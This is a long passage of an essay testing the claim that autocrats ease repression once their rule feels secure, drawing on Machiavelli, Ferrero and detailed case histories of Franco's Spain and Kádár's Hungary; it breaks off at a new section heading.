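# Autocracies that relaxed repression once their rule felt secure

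## The claim that rulers repress mainly because they feel threatened

Autocracies differ widely in how much violence they use against their own people, and a single government can change almost as much over its lifetime. Francisco Franco's regime in Spain shot tens of thousands of its enemies during and after the civil war of 1936–1939. By the mid-1960s it held far fewer political prisoners, and in 1966 it stopped routinely censoring newspapers before printing. János Kádár's government in Hungary executed more than two hundred people after the uprising of 1956, then in 1963 amnestied most of those still in prison for taking part. Stalin's successors in the Soviet Union emptied most of the labour camps, and Mao's successors in China cancelled the convictions and political labels of millions. In all four countries the ruling group kept its monopoly of power while it eased repression. The Gulf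 monarchies are a different case, because oil money let them buy much of the acceptance that other autocrats extracted by force.

The instrumental view holds that rulers repress mainly to keep power, so repression falls when threats to their power fall. This is a common explanation for why a ruler who has had thousands of people shot, and who has the men, the prisons and evidently the willingness to carry on, would instead free his prisoners while still in charge. Repression here means coercion by a state against people under its rule to prevent or punish opposition. It includes killing, prison and exile, and also censorship, surveillance and the loss of civil status. Relaxation means a lasting fall in the severity or reach of repression while the regime stays autocratic.

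Some writers on artificial intelligence apply the instrumental view to a future ruler whose loyal AI systems would make him practically impossible to remove. They argue that he would have little reason to be cruel. No ruler has yet been that safe, so the closest thing to evidence is the record of autocrats who came to feel safer.

### The argument and its rivals

Set out in steps, the instrumental view runs as follows.

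1. A ruler wants to stay in power, whatever else he wants.
2. Repression protects him against people who might remove him.
3. Repression also costs him something, so he will not use much more of it than his safety seems to require.
4. Therefore, when he comes to believe that the threats have shrunk, he will repress less.

Most political scientists who study repression take it for granted that leaders want to stay in power. deMeritt (2016), in *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence*, reviewed more than forty years of their work and described this wish as its axiom. The reasoning is that leaders must stay in office to achieve any of their other aims. This is a good argument for putting survival first, but it doesn't show that survival is the only aim. It can even count against the claim that rulers repress mainly because they feel threatened, since a ruler who feels secure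 is freer to pursue other plans, which may include ridding the nation of minorities or ending private farming. The claim therefore also depends on the assumption, rarely stated by its supporters, that a ruler's other aims seldom require much repression.

The step about cost is also weaker than it looks. According to deMeritt, repression is cheap compared with the main alternative, giving opponents some of what they want, because every government already has police and soldiers. A ruler who finds it cheap may keep much of it running as insurance. Still, camps and informers take money, prisoners do less useful work than free people, and a large secret police is itself a danger to the ruler it serves. Some of the studies in deMeritt's review also found that harsh repression reduces protest for a while but increases it later.

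The evidence that threats raise repression is strong. Governments answer dissent with coercion so regularly that researchers call the pattern the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness". Researchers disagree little about the general pattern, but somewhat about which kinds of dissent count. One study in the review compared demonstrations, strikes, riots, guerrilla attacks and revolutions, and found that only guerrilla war made repression more likely. Much of the research, however, assumes the rulers' motive without testing it. *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (Ritter 2014), for example, builds a formal model on three assumptions common in the field, one of which is that authorities repress to remain in office. Evidence that repression increases when threats rise also does not establish that it eases when they fall. According to deMeritt's summary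 of Ritter's results, conditions that make repression rarer, such as a stable executive, can also make it wider and harsher when it does occur.

Other motives can produce the same killings and arrests. They matter because they give different forecasts for a ruler who feels safe.

Rulers may also repress for ideological reasons. A government that kills people because of their class, faith or race can be expected to ease off once it has completed its programme or stopped believing in it. Revenge is harder to distinguish from a response to threat. The victors of a civil war may kill until they have taken their revenge, and the killing then declines because few targets remain. Their rule has usually become more secure over the same years, so a historian who compares only the two trends may wrongly conclude that security reduced the repression.

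Secure rulers are least likely to relax repression if they repress out of cruelty for its own sake. *Fear and Politics*, Podunavac's essay on fear in political thought, quotes the Greek historian Thucydides on the Thracian soldiers who sacked the town of Mycalessus and killed everyone in it, including the children and animals. Thucydides thought the Thracian race was bloodiest "when it has nothing to fear". On this account, fear restrains cruelty, so rulers who felt safe would be crueler. The example is weak evidence about governments, because the soldiers were passing through a town they would never have to rule. The mechanism is still possible, though, and nothing in the instrumental argument excludes it.

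Repression may also persist out of habit. Davenport and Appel, in *The Death and Life of State Repression*, studied spells of repression between 1976 and 2006 and concluded that it is "sticky", meaning that it changes slowly, adapts poorly to circumstances, and seldom shifts unless something disturbs the ruling group. If they are right, the death of a leader such as Stalin or Mao may matter more than any decline in threats. Davenport and Loyle, in *The States Must Be Crazy*, ask why authorities keep using repression when it sometimes reduces protest and sometimes provokes more. They examined records of the United States government's campaign against the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist organisation of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Although their case comes from a democracy, the same puzzle applies to autocracies. Rulers who keep using repression without knowing whether it works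 will not necessarily stop once they feel secure.

Finally, the police and soldiers who make arrests for rulers have some discretion, as deMeritt notes. They can commit abuses without orders or decline to carry out the abuses they are ordered to commit. Their careers can also give them a reason to repress, since a security service whose budget depends on finding enemies has a reason to keep finding them. The ruler usually relies on that same service to tell him how many enemies he has.

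### Machiavelli's calculation and Ferrero's fear

The idea that a violent ruler can safely become mild is at least five centuries old. In chapter 8 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli asks why some men who took power by treachery and massacre lived securely among their own citizens afterwards, while others could not hold a state by cruelty even in peacetime. His main example is Agathocles, a potter's son who rose through the army of Syracuse, in Sicily. Agathocles called the people and the senate together as if for public business, then signalled his soldiers to kill all the senators and the richest citizens. He went on to rule without civil disturbance, and felt secure enough to take part of his army to Africa while Carthage was besieging Syracuse.

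Machiavelli distinguishes between cruelty used well and cruelty used badly. A ruler uses it well, "if of evil it is possible to speak well", when he commits his cruelties all at once, needs them for his security, and does not continue them unless they can benefit his subjects. He uses it badly when his cruelties are few at first but multiply over time. Machiavelli therefore advises a usurper to work out in advance every injury he must inflict and inflict them all together. The usurper can then reassure people and win them over with benefits, given out slowly so that people enjoy them for longer. A ruler who does otherwise, "either from timidity or evil advice", must always keep the knife in his hand.

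This is a cold version of the instrumental view, in which the later mildness is part of the same plan as the massacre rather than a change of heart. Machiavelli's second example shows that such planning can secure a ruler against his subjects but not against outside rivals. Oliverotto da Fermo murdered his uncle and the leading men of Fermo at a banquet, killed the malcontents who could harm him, and was secure in the city within a year. Then Cesare Borgia tricked him, captured him, and had him strangled.

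The biographical sketch *Guglielmo Ferrero* (2023) records that Ferrero, an Italian historian of ancient Rome, complained that in Fascist Italy he could neither travel nor stay at home without the police following him. He left for good in October 1930 and took a professorship in Geneva. His last major book, *The Principles of Power*, appeared in English in 1942. It argues that people set up governments because they fear one another, but then come to fear the government as well, because a government that can protect them can also crush them. The government also fears the people it rules, since they may revolt. Ferrero thought legitimacy calms both sides. By legitimacy he meant a principle, such as hereditary monarchy or free election, by which rulers and ruled alike accept that someone has the right to command. A ruler who can count on willing obedience fears his subjects less and has less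 need to terrorise them.

A usurper has no such principle behind him because he broke the one that existed. Podunavac, in the *CSD Bulletin* (1997), quotes Ferrero's remark that when legality collapses, "the first to feel fear are the destroyers themselves". Ferrero described what follows in a statement that a New Zealand newspaper, the *Dominion*, printed in 1933 as *Revolutionary Usurpation*. The man who seizes power by force expects the illegality to be brief. But it provokes distrust and criticism, which alarm him because his authority has no solid basis in law, and he defends himself with more force and with corruption. People come to hate him for this, and their hatred drives him to further violence. Unable to become legitimate, he tries to justify himself by results, such as a conquest, a new civilisation or a great danger averted. Every doubt about his policies then becomes a doubt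 about his right to rule, so he must declare himself infallible and silence all independent criticism. Ferrero thought this could end only in catastrophe, and gave the assassination of Julius Caesar and Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo as examples.

Machiavelli and Ferrero both connect cruelty with insecurity, but they disagree about the ruler's state of mind. Machiavelli's successful prince calculates. He kills those who could hurt him, which makes him safe, and then he stops. Ferrero's usurper is frightened, and his violence makes him less safe, so he can never kill enough people to feel secure. A calculating ruler's violence should therefore come early, fall on people with real power to resist, and decline, while a frightened ruler's violence should grow and spread to harmless critics. One finding in deMeritt's review, that governments tend to overreact to fairly modest demands, fits Ferrero's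 account better, though a calculating ruler might also punish small demands to discourage large ones.

Ferrero's theory in its strict form, however, fits Franco and Kádár poorly. Franco took power by winning a civil war, and the Soviet army installed Kádár. Neither had much claim to legitimacy at the start, yet both grew milder and ruled for more than thirty years. Ferrero's followers can reply that such men gained some acceptance with time, or that fear can fade for reasons he overlooked. Chuliá's *La Ley de Prensa de 1966* takes a similar view of Franco's press law, arguing that dictators loosen such controls when they are less afraid of losing power and keeping the controls looks more dangerous than easing them. The disagreement affects what "secure" means. If Machiavelli is right, a ruler is secure when nobody can overthrow him, but if Ferrero is right, he must also believe that people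 accept him, and guards alone cannot give him that belief.

### What to count, and whose sense of danger

Repression takes many forms, which do not increase and decrease together. Davenport's *State Repression and Political Order* lists harassment, surveillance, bans, arrests, torture and mass killing. Researchers commonly separate violations of physical integrity (killing, torture, disappearance, political imprisonment) from restrictions on speech, assembly, travel and belief. Governments may use one method in place of another. If a police force stops beating suspects and starts reading everyone's post, whether it has become milder depends on which methods are counted.

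*The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, Davenport's study of 137 countries from 1976 to 1996, calls state behaviour "pacified" when both killing and restriction decline, and "tamed" when killing declines but the restrictions stay. Davenport was studying the effects of democracy, but the distinction suits dictatorships at least as well. A regime that stays autocratic must keep some restrictions, or it would soon have organised competitors, so relaxation can normally achieve taming at most. Taming spares people who would otherwise have died, but the claim that a secure ruler stopped killing is still much narrower than the claim that he left people alone.

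The word "threat" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to a ruler's actual security, which is how likely he is to keep power, or to his felt security, which is how safe he believes he is. The instrumental view is about felt security, because people act on their beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong. A dictator may fear plots in a quiet country, or feel safe the week before a coup. Even an honest assessment is difficult. *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* points out that the same group can be a major threat in one country and a minor annoyance in another, because of the other groups around it. A ruler who punishes criticism also loses the easiest way to find out what his subjects think of him.

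Governments also announce threats before anyone has done anything. Davenport (2015), in *Licensing Repression*, contrasts coercion that responds to dissent with coercion meant to prevent it, and gives the American campaign against communists from the 1930s to the 1960s as an example of the second kind. By naming a threat, a government in effect gives itself a licence to pursue people with less political backlash than usual. So a dictator's speech about enemies of the state is poor evidence that he was afraid of them. If supporters of the instrumental view treat every wave of arrests as proof that the ruler felt threatened, and every quiet year as proof that he felt safe, no possible history could count against their theory. They need separate evidence of his state of mind, such as private letters, minutes of closed meetings, police reports written for him, or the size of his bodyguard.

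Figures on repression can be misleading. Suppose two dictatorships each hold fifty political prisoners. In one, people grumble openly in cafés, a few small magazines criticise ministers, and the police mostly let it pass. In the other, nobody has tried any of this since their neighbours disappeared twenty years ago. People in the second country obey out of residual fear, which is left over from earlier terror and allows a regime to repress less without losing control. Machiavelli recognised this effect in chapter 17 of *The Prince*, where he advises rulers to rely on fear more than on love, because people break the bonds of love whenever it suits them, while fear works by "a dread of punishment which never fails".

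Later scholars have treated this as a problem of observation. According to deMeritt, Ritter and Conrad distinguish three situations by what an outsider can see. When a government punishes a protest after it has happened, both the protest and the repression are visible. When the government represses first and prevents the protest, only the repression is visible. When would-be protesters stay at home because they expect punishment, neither is visible. Some researchers use the same reasoning to explain why the most complete autocracies can look less violent than half-democratic states. Citizens of these autocracies have good reason to expect swift reprisals, so few of them protest.

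Residual fear is consistent with the instrumental view, since a ruler who stops shooting people because they already obey is behaving as the view predicts. But it changes the lesson, because the earlier shootings may have produced the security that allowed the ruler to be milder. It also makes the number of prisoners an unreliable measure of repression. A better measure is the penalty for the same act at different dates. If handing out a leaflet led to a firing squad in one decade and a fine in a later one, the regime has relaxed, however many people handed out leaflets. This measure can fail where nobody dares to commit the act, and then the laws still in force and the size of the secret police may be better evidence than court records.

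### Five questions for each case

When a violent dictatorship becomes less violent, the change is consistent with the instrumental view but also with several rival explanations. To tell them apart, we need to answer five questions.

1. How large was the relaxation? The answer has to cover which kinds of repression declined and which did not, and who was left out. An amnesty for most prisoners may exclude the ones whom the regime fears most.

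2. Did security rise first? The instrumental view requires it. But governments also free prisoners when they are in trouble: deMeritt counts releases and mass pardons among the concessions that states make to an opposition they cannot easily suppress. Machiavelli warned that kindness in bad times wins no gratitude, because people see that the ruler had no choice. Relaxation can also produce security, by reconciling people to the regime, and in that case the two will rise together without safety having caused the mildness.

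3. Is there evidence of what the rulers thought? A historian who can show that the leaders discussed their own safety and concluded that they could afford to ease off has something much better than a coincidence of dates. Public explanations are worth less, since a dictator who frees prisoners under pressure will naturally say that he did it from strength.

4. What rival causes were at work? The old ruler may have died, or his successors may have wanted protection from one another. Foreign lenders may have asked for better manners. The regime may have needed engineers who were sitting in its camps, or run out of enemies to take revenge on, or lost interest in its own ideology. Several of these can operate at once, and the instrumental view has to explain something that they leave unexplained.

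5. Did repression return with new threats? If it did, the instrumental view gains support, because the violence followed the danger up as well as down. The same result shows how little the relaxation had changed the regime: the ruler had kept the means and the willingness, and his subjects were safe for as long as he felt safe. If a new threat appeared and the regime held back, then something besides calculation had changed, perhaps the beliefs of its leaders or the readiness of its soldiers to fire.

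## Spain under Franco, 1939–1975

Francisco Franco ruled Spain from his victory in the civil war in 1939 until he died in November 1975, though his ministers changed. He confirmed thousands of death sentences after the war, and in July 1965 he presided over the cabinet that agreed to let newspapers go to press without a censor's approval. A change of leader therefore cannot explain why the regime became milder, as it might in the Soviet and Chinese cases.

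### Fewer prisoners and fewer executions

Most historians estimate that the regime executed between 20,000 and 50,000 people after the civil war ended. It also held nearly 300,000 supporters of the defeated Republic as political prisoners, according to Time magazine. Thousands left prison by joining the Blue Division, the force Franco sent to fight beside the German army on the Eastern Front. Some 25,000 worked out the rest of their sentences on his civil-war monument in the Guadarrama mountains. Amnesties freed others. One, marking the coronation of Pope John XXIII in 1958, released every prisoner with two years or less to serve.

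Some time after that amnesty the government admitted to holding 1,068 political prisoners, and later that year the retiring director of prisons put the number at 683. He boasted that only the Netherlands, among Western nations, imprisoned a smaller share of its people. Western observers doubted him, and Time suggested that Franco might have reclassified some political prisoners as criminals. Just after the director spoke, news came that courts in Barcelona had sentenced 15 people to between one and twelve years for "military rebellion", the regime's term for opposing it. Even if the true number of political prisoners was several times the official count, it had fallen enormously since 1939.

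Executions fell as well. Portal González (2014), in *Los muertos del régimen de Franco entre 1952 y 1975*, found at least 70 between 1952 and 1975: 54 in the 1950s, 8 in the 1960s and 8 in the 1970s. She began in 1952 because the last guerrillas, republicans who had kept fighting in the hills after the civil war, disappeared that year.

She had no official list of names. The published statistics come from the Supreme Court, give only numbers, and leave out the military courts, which were responsible for more than half of the executions in her period. A military archive in Madrid holds more than 30,000 case files, but researchers can search them only by the name of the accused, and data-protection law barred her from seeing any case after 1964. She therefore compiled the names from the writer Daniel Sueiro's interviews with the executioners, another book on executioners, a list on the internet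 and the archive of the newspaper *ABC*. She thinks her count for the civilian courts is nearly complete and her count for the military courts is probably too low. Antonio Troncoso, hardly a neutral witness since he had sat on a military court in 1970, told her that the army had not executed many of its own men.

The drop from 54 to 8 overstates how far political repression fell. Twenty-two of the 54 died in 1952 and 1953, when the regime was still executing captured guerrillas, and many of the others were ordinary murderers. Civilian courts sent nobody to execution after 1959. That part of the decline followed a European trend. By Portal González's figures, the United Kingdom hanged 102 people between 1952 and 1964, then stopped. Political executions in Spain became rare but continued. Of the 16 people Spain executed from 1960 onwards, she classes only two as common criminals.

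According to Portal González, everyone on her list had killed someone or helped to, and the regime in these years never executed anybody for dissent alone. The first claim is too strong, because in August 1963 the regime executed two anarchists, Joaquín Delgado and Francisco Granado, for bombings in Madrid that injured people but killed nobody. She also checked many of her cases in a newspaper that was censored until 1966. Her second claim is safer, and it marks a change from the 1940s, when people could be executed just for having held the wrong office under the Republic.

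She separately counted at least 59 people who died in clashes with the police and the Civil Guard, the militarised rural police. She started with lists that left-wing groups had published online and checked them against the press. The dead include armed militants, demonstrators, drivers who failed to stop at roadblocks, and a few people in custody, one of whom the Civil Guard had forced to drink the contents of a petrol bomb. Only one of these deaths occurred in the 1950s and 11 in the 1960s, while the rest occurred between 1970 and 1975, including 20 in 1975 alone. In the regime's last years, the police killed far more people than were executed, so a count of death sentences leaves out most of the killing.

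### From military courts to a civilian one

In the 1950s a Spaniard who organised a strike or handed out leaflets could face a court martial. A decree of September 1960 restated the rule, defining military rebellion to include spreading false or slanted news, holding meetings or demonstrations meant to disturb order or discredit the state, and striking for political purposes. The jurist Manuel Ballbé, whom Portal González quotes, thought this helped push some opponents into armed action, because the law punished peaceful protest as harshly as violence.

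A law of 2 December 1963 moved most such cases to a new civilian court in Madrid, the Public Order Court. The court, made up of a president and two other judges, heard cases from the whole country and took over the work of a special tribunal that had tried freemasons and communists since 1940. Meetings, talks and demonstrations no longer counted as military rebellion, but most of them remained crimes.

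*La oposición al franquismo en las sentencias del TOP* (Nuñez de Prado Clavell and Ramirez Ruiz, 2013) analyses 348 of the court's judgments, a tenth of the total. Excluding common crime, 53 per cent of the offences came from the workers' movement, 23 per cent from Basque and other nationalists, and 15 per cent from the universities. In the cases against the Communist Party and the Workers' Commissions, the illegal union close to it, the most common charge was illegal propaganda, at 40 per cent, followed by illegal association, at 25 per cent. Terrorism made up 2 per cent. People also appeared before the court for insulting Franco while drunk. Dionisio Ridruejo, once one of the regime's own ideologues, appeared before it in 1964 for attending an opposition meeting in Munich and publishing abroad.

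People still went to prison for leaflets, but they were tried in a better kind of court and were likely to receive shorter sentences. Measured by the penalty for the same act at different dates, repression relaxed modestly.

Foreign pressure explains the transfer of political cases from military courts to a new civilian court better than felt security does. In 1962, miners in Asturias began a wave of strikes, and the government suspended civil liberties in three provinces. The International Commission of Jurists published a report criticising the state of the rule of law in Spain. The government asked to join the European Economic Community, and more than a hundred Spanish opposition figures went to Munich to argue that Europe should demand democracy first. Executions in 1963 caused more protest. Nuñez de Prado Clavell and Ramirez Ruiz see the new court as an attempt to make Spanish justice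 look less military and more civilised. Ysàs (2007), in *El régimen franquista frente a la oposición*, agrees that criticism, mostly from abroad, forced the change. Franco's government gave way because it wanted to join the Community, but military courts continued to hear some political cases.

The last legal change was a decree-law of 31 March 1969, which ended liability for every offence committed before 1 April 1939. Until then, a Spaniard could still be executed for acts committed during the Civil War, as the Communist Julián Grimau was in 1963. The decree barred new prosecutions but left old convictions in place, so it did not rehabilitate those already convicted. It posed little risk to the regime, because thirty years had passed and the defeated generation was no longer a danger. The government was still repressing younger opponents, however. Nine weeks earlier, it had suspended civil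 liberties throughout Spain to deal with students and strikers, most of whom had been children in 1939 or not yet born.

### Why Franco accepted the Press Law

Control of information protects a dictator against every kind of opponent. Elisa Chuliá, a political scientist who has studied Franco's press policy closely, considers such control his main means of staying in power. The Press Law of 1966, which loosened that control, is therefore the best test of why he relaxed repression.

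The press law of 1966 replaced one from 1938, under which the government decided how many newspapers could exist, who could edit them and who could work as a journalist. Officials vetted nearly 4,000 journalists and admitted slightly fewer than half. Censors read each issue before it went to press, which even Mussolini and Hitler had chosen not to require, and the ministry sent out daily instructions on what to print. The new law ended routine censorship before publication and relied on punishment afterwards. Owners could now start newspapers and choose their editors, subject to conditions. They still had to deposit copies with the ministry before distribution, and the ministry could seize an issue, fine the company or suspend the title. An editor who collected three penalties lost the right to edit. By the time Franco died, ministers had opened more than 1,300 cases under the law and imposed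 a penalty in about 30 per cent of them.

Chuliá argues that rulers loosen such controls only when two conditions hold at once. They must be less afraid of losing power, which gives them the opportunity. They must also believe that the old controls have become the greater danger, which gives them the need. The danger is a loss of legitimacy.

Most earlier explanations held that outside forces had pushed Franco into it. Her case against them rests largely on dates. Foreign hostility peaked in 1946, when France closed the border and joined the United States and Britain in calling for Franco's peaceful removal. Between 1945 and 1948 the regime blocked every proposal to amend the press law, including several from its own press officials. If foreign pressure could have moved Franco on this point, it should have done so then. After 1950 the pressure eased, and he switched from refusing reform to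 postponing it.

Pressure to relax censorship finally worked when it came from the Catholic Church, which had supported Franco in the war and gave his rule much of its claim to legitimacy. The bishops wanted more freedom for their own publications and had no wish to bring him down. In the mid-1950s the Church accounted for 19 per cent of the print run of Spanish dailies and 70 per cent of that of magazines, and state censors interfered with much of it. The Catholic weekly *Ecclesia*, which state censors had left alone since 1944, campaigned through the 1950s for a press law with defined offences and independent courts. In the spring of 1959 the senior bishops wrote to Franco asking him to lift press censorship. The letter greatly annoyed him, but he feared an open quarrel with the Church, and in May his information minister announced a commission to draft a new law.

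By then other people inside the regime also wanted the change. Some worried that Spaniards were turning to foreign radio stations, especially communist ones, because Spanish newspapers told them so little. Many feared that Franco would die and leave behind a law that nobody could defend in public. The regime also had an opportunity to act, because it had come through student protests in 1956 and a general strike that the Communists called in 1959, and it was coming out of the recession its own economic stabilisation plan had caused.

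Manuel Fraga, the information minister from 1962, brought the press bill to cabinet in July 1965. Two of the most powerful ministers opposed it: Luis Carrero Blanco, who ran Franco's office, and Camilo Alonso Vega, who ran the police. According to Fraga's memoirs, Franco said that he did not believe in freedom of the press, but that the weak governments of the early century had managed to rule with a free press amid all that anarchy, so his could too. Such direct evidence of how secure a dictator felt is rare, but Fraga had good reason to present his law favorably. Chuliá also wonders whether Franco meant the comparison seriously, because the new law was much stricter than the one in force under those governments.

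Her claim that the regime acted in relative calm needs some qualifying too. Fraga took office just after the strikes and the Munich meeting of 1962, and by her own account he hoped to satisfy the opposition's more reasonable demands before they attracted more supporters. According to Ysàs, student unrest was on the cabinet's agenda almost constantly from 1965. Even so, Franco seems to have felt sure in 1965 that he could handle the trouble he faced.

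The explanations that Chuliá rejects are weaker than hers. Marxist writers attributed the law to foreign or Spanish business interests, and other historians attributed it to modernisation, but she objects that nobody has explained how economic growth would change a minister's mind. If business had wanted the law, the newspaper companies should have led the campaign, but they hardly took part, preferring to settle their daily disputes with the ministry quietly. The wish for acceptance abroad was certainly a factor, as Chuliá concedes, and Fraga wanted a Spain that Europe would accept. But it had been just as strong a reason for reform in the 1950s, when nothing changed. Pressure from the Church is a more serious rival explanation. Chuliá includes it in her second condition because the bishops' displeasure made the old law dangerous to keep. That seems fair, since the bishops were complaining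 as partners in the regime, but it means that a threat, though a mild one from a friend, helped to produce the reform.

Chuliá's explanation therefore supports the instrumental view less than it first appears to. Franco faced no serious risk of losing power after about 1950, and for more than a decade he used that security to keep the press law as it was. He changed it when keeping it began to look disadvantageous. Security allowed him to relax control of the press but, on this evidence, gave him no reason to do so.

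### Repression after 1968

Relaxing repression often makes the ruler's position less comfortable. Chuliá's doctoral thesis, *Evolución silenciosa de las dictaduras* (1997), divides the life of a dictatorship into three phases: it rules by arbitrary measures, then begins to bind itself by rules, then loosens its hold on some public freedom. She dates the second phase in Spain from 1949 and the third from 1963. A dictatorship enters the second phase, she argues, only when its leaders see the threats to their survival shrinking. Once they feel safer, the ruling group has less reason to stick together, and ordinary people start talking about politics again. Each development encourages the other, and open opposition returns.

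The press began to do this within weeks. In April 1966 a confidential note from the information ministry reported that the public was uneasy, because most people had not believed that strikes and student protests could happen in Spain and were now reading about them in the newspaper. Editors found that criticism increased sales. The weekly *Cambio 16*, which the ministry punished more than most, printed about 20,000 copies in 1972 and nearly 200,000 two years later. Ministers came to regret the law, but repealing it would have exposed their weakness, enforcing it strictly would have confirmed their critics' claims, and leaving it alone let the criticism grow.

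Meanwhile the strikes multiplied. Ysàs cites official union figures, which tend to be too low, of 811 disputes involving 441,042 workers in 1973 and 1,193 involving 625,971 in 1974. Franco's regime treated the strikes as a challenge to its existence, because it claimed to have abolished social conflict and nearly every strike was illegal. Most other governments in Europe would have treated them as labour disputes.

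The government turned harsher in August 1968, after the Basque separatist organisation ETA killed Melitón Manzanas, the head of the political police in San Sebastián. It declared a state of exception in the province of Guipúzcoa, suspending some of the nominal rights of Spaniards there. The killing also prompted it to restore, that same month, the part of the 1960 decree that treated political strikes and propaganda as military rebellion. Nonviolent strikers and pamphleteers could again face a court martial, less than five years after the Public Order Court had opened the way to civilian trials for such offences.

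In January 1969 the government extended the state of exception to the whole country. A main reason was protest in the universities. The measure suspended rights including the privacy of the home and the rule that police must free a detainee or bring him before a judge within 72 hours. Police reported arresting 735 people in the following weeks, 315 of them students. A second nationwide state of exception, in December 1970, led to 1,221 arrests. The government had already used regional states of exception against strikers in 1962 and 1967, although the 1960s can look like a decade of steady relaxation.

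The Public Order Court also grew busier, partly because the government had given it cases of illegal gun possession, and in 1972 the government added a second investigating court to keep up. By the end of 1976 the Public Order Court had opened 22,660 proceedings affecting 50,609 people and had formally charged 8,943 of them, according to totals that Ysàs quotes from Juan José del Águila, the court's historian. Being investigated was itself a warning, even though fewer than one in five of those investigated were charged.

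The second nationwide state of exception coincided with the trial of 16 ETA members by a military court in Burgos. The court passed several death sentences, which Franco commuted after protests in Spain and abroad. Portal González quotes a history of ETA's victims that describes the trial as the best motive many young Basques ever had for joining the group. Police violence also stirred opposition among workers. In March 1972, police fired on a demonstration of shipyard workers in El Ferrol, Franco's birthplace, and killed two of them. A general strike then shut down the town.

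In December 1973 ETA killed Carrero Blanco, by then prime minister. The government executed two men in March 1974, one of them the anarchist Salvador Puig Antich, who had shot a policeman while resisting arrest. In the first half of 1975 ETA and FRAP, an armed Maoist group, killed eleven policemen and civil guards. A decree-law that August raised the penalties for such attacks and sped up the trials. Ysàs describes it as a kind of permanent state of exception that the government could use against the whole opposition. On 27 September firing squads shot three members of FRAP and two of ETA. Most European governments recalled their ambassadors. Franco appeared before a crowd of supporters in Madrid a few days later, and died within two months.

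This partly fits the instrumental view, since the regime had relaxed as its old enemies disappeared and became harsher again when new ones arrived. But repression also created opposition. Arrests, trials and shootings produced recruits, set off sympathy strikes and angered bishops, which alarmed the government further, in a spiral like the one Ferrero described. Ysàs reads the executions of 1975 as an act of force by a weakening regime.

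The instrumental view also has to explain why repression did not return to its old level. From 1969 onwards Carrero Blanco spoke of ending subversion, and in 1972 he demanded that subversive teachers and students leave the universities for ever. Yet the government made no major change to its repressive laws between 1971 and 1973, and in practice it began to treat the universities as lost. By 1972 the information ministry had a list of some 500 troublesome intellectuals, including many of Spain's best-known writers. Being on such a list would have been extremely dangerous in 1940, but the ministry's proposals now included winning some of them over. Ysàs's explanation is that the opposition had spread so widely that only severe and general repression could have stopped it, and that would have done the regime great damage. A state that called itself Catholic also could not easily imprison large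 numbers of clergy, and in 1973 ministers studying how to deal with rebellious priests advised against prosecution except in very serious cases.

### Did early terror buy the later calm?

The historian Julio Aróstegui gives a grimmer explanation of why Franco could rule more mildly. In a passage that Portal González quotes, he writes that 1952 marked the end of the generation that had brought in the Republic and then defended it in arms. He argues that twelve years of "investment" in terror, violence and social control secured the regime for the next three decades. If he is right, another ruler could relax repression as Franco did in the 1960s only after terror like that of the 1940s.

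The order of events fits the pattern, and so do some details of daily life under the regime, where lingering fear led people to do work that officials would otherwise have had to do. In 1951 the information ministry began handing prior censorship over to the newspapers' own editors, and by about 1965 it carried it out itself only in Madrid and Barcelona. According to Chuliá, most journalists had come to take government interference for granted.

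But the claim is hard to prove from one country. Franco also had the Church's support until the 1960s, and foreign governments had largely stopped trying to remove him by 1950. Nobody knows how he would have fared with a tenth of the executions. The regime locked up nearly 300,000 people, so it was probably not limiting repression to what its safety required. Revenge would explain much of the killing just as well, and killing for revenge would also have left few active enemies by 1952.

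Aróstegui's three decades are also too long. The regime lasted 23 years after 1952, and in the last seven it again used courts martial against strikers and declared nationwide states of exception. Fear of the regime had begun to fade. The terror of the 1940s had secured obedience from the people who lived through it, but by 1968 Franco was also governing their children, who the evidence suggests were less afraid. The students and young workers who led the protests of the 1960s had grown up after the war. Of the 3,527 journalists who joined the official register between 1963 and 1977, three quarters were born in 1931 or later and about a third after 1945. Chuliá thinks that they probably lacked their older colleagues' memories and fear of authority, and publishers often had to hold them back. Even in the army, Portal González notes, officers too young to have fought in the war had begun by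 the late 1950s to find some of the regime's measures disproportionate.

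## Hungary under Kádár, 1956–1963 and after

János Kádár's security came from abroad, whereas Franco's had come mostly from a Spanish army that had won a war and a Church that approved of the result. The Soviet army attacked Budapest on 4 November 1956 to put down a popular uprising, and it installed Kádár as head of a new government. A few days earlier he had been a minister in the uprising's own government. He had hardly any supporters and no troops. He led Hungary until 1988, and for most of that time Hungarians had good reason to believe that Soviet soldiers would fight again to keep the communists in power. Hungary is therefore the nearest historical parallel to a ruler whose safety does not depend on the people he rules. Loyal AI systems might one day put a ruler in that position.

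Kádár's government went on executing people for almost five years, then relaxed repression further than most of its neighbours in the Soviet bloc. The length of the executions doesn't fit the instrumental view in its simplest form, which would predict a short burst of violence because Hungarians had no chance of defeating the Soviet army.

### Five years of reprisals

Armed resistance to Soviet troops lasted about a week, but political resistance continued. Workers' councils, which had formed in the factories during the uprising, called general strikes that effectively shut the country down again, according to Hungarian Review's *Revising Recent History and Constructing Counter-Revolution* (2017).

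On 16 November 1956, Kádár told his party's leaders that the focus must be on dictatorship, according to Rubicon's *Reprisals in Hungary, 1956*. Ten days later, he publicly promised "life without fear". In December, a new party militia of about 10,000 men, with Soviet help, took part in several shootings of unarmed crowds. The one at Salgótarján, an industrial town in the north, killed between 50 and 130 people. The government outlawed the workers' councils, arrested their leaders and declared martial law. By mid-January 1957, it had broken most open resistance.

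Most of the trials after the uprising took place between 1957 and 1959. By the usual estimates, the regime executed about 230 people, imprisoned some 21,600 and interned 13,000. Summary courts tried 513 people within a year and sentenced 70 of them to death. The first of these, József Soltész, was shot by a firing squad for hiding weapons. In 1957 new people's tribunals took over the most serious political cases. They could sentence a prisoner to death even if he had appealed for a lighter sentence, and they could condemn people for things they had done as teenagers.

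By October 1957 the regime had executed 110 people for their part in the uprising, about half the eventual total. That December the interior minister, Béla Biszku, complained to the party's Political Committee about light sentences and too little "physical annihilation". Kádár agreed that they had not yet dealt with the main leaders in this way. The last executions, of three men who had fought in Baross Square in Budapest, took place on 26 August 1961.

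The courts punished people for what they had done in 1956, so ideology alone does not explain who was punished. The party wanted the trials to prove that class enemies had led the "counter-revolution", its name for the uprising. But a report of November 1958 found that only 6.6 per cent of those executed or imprisoned counted as class enemies, while more than half were workers or peasants, the classes in whose name the party ruled.

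### Imre Nagy and the reasons for the delay

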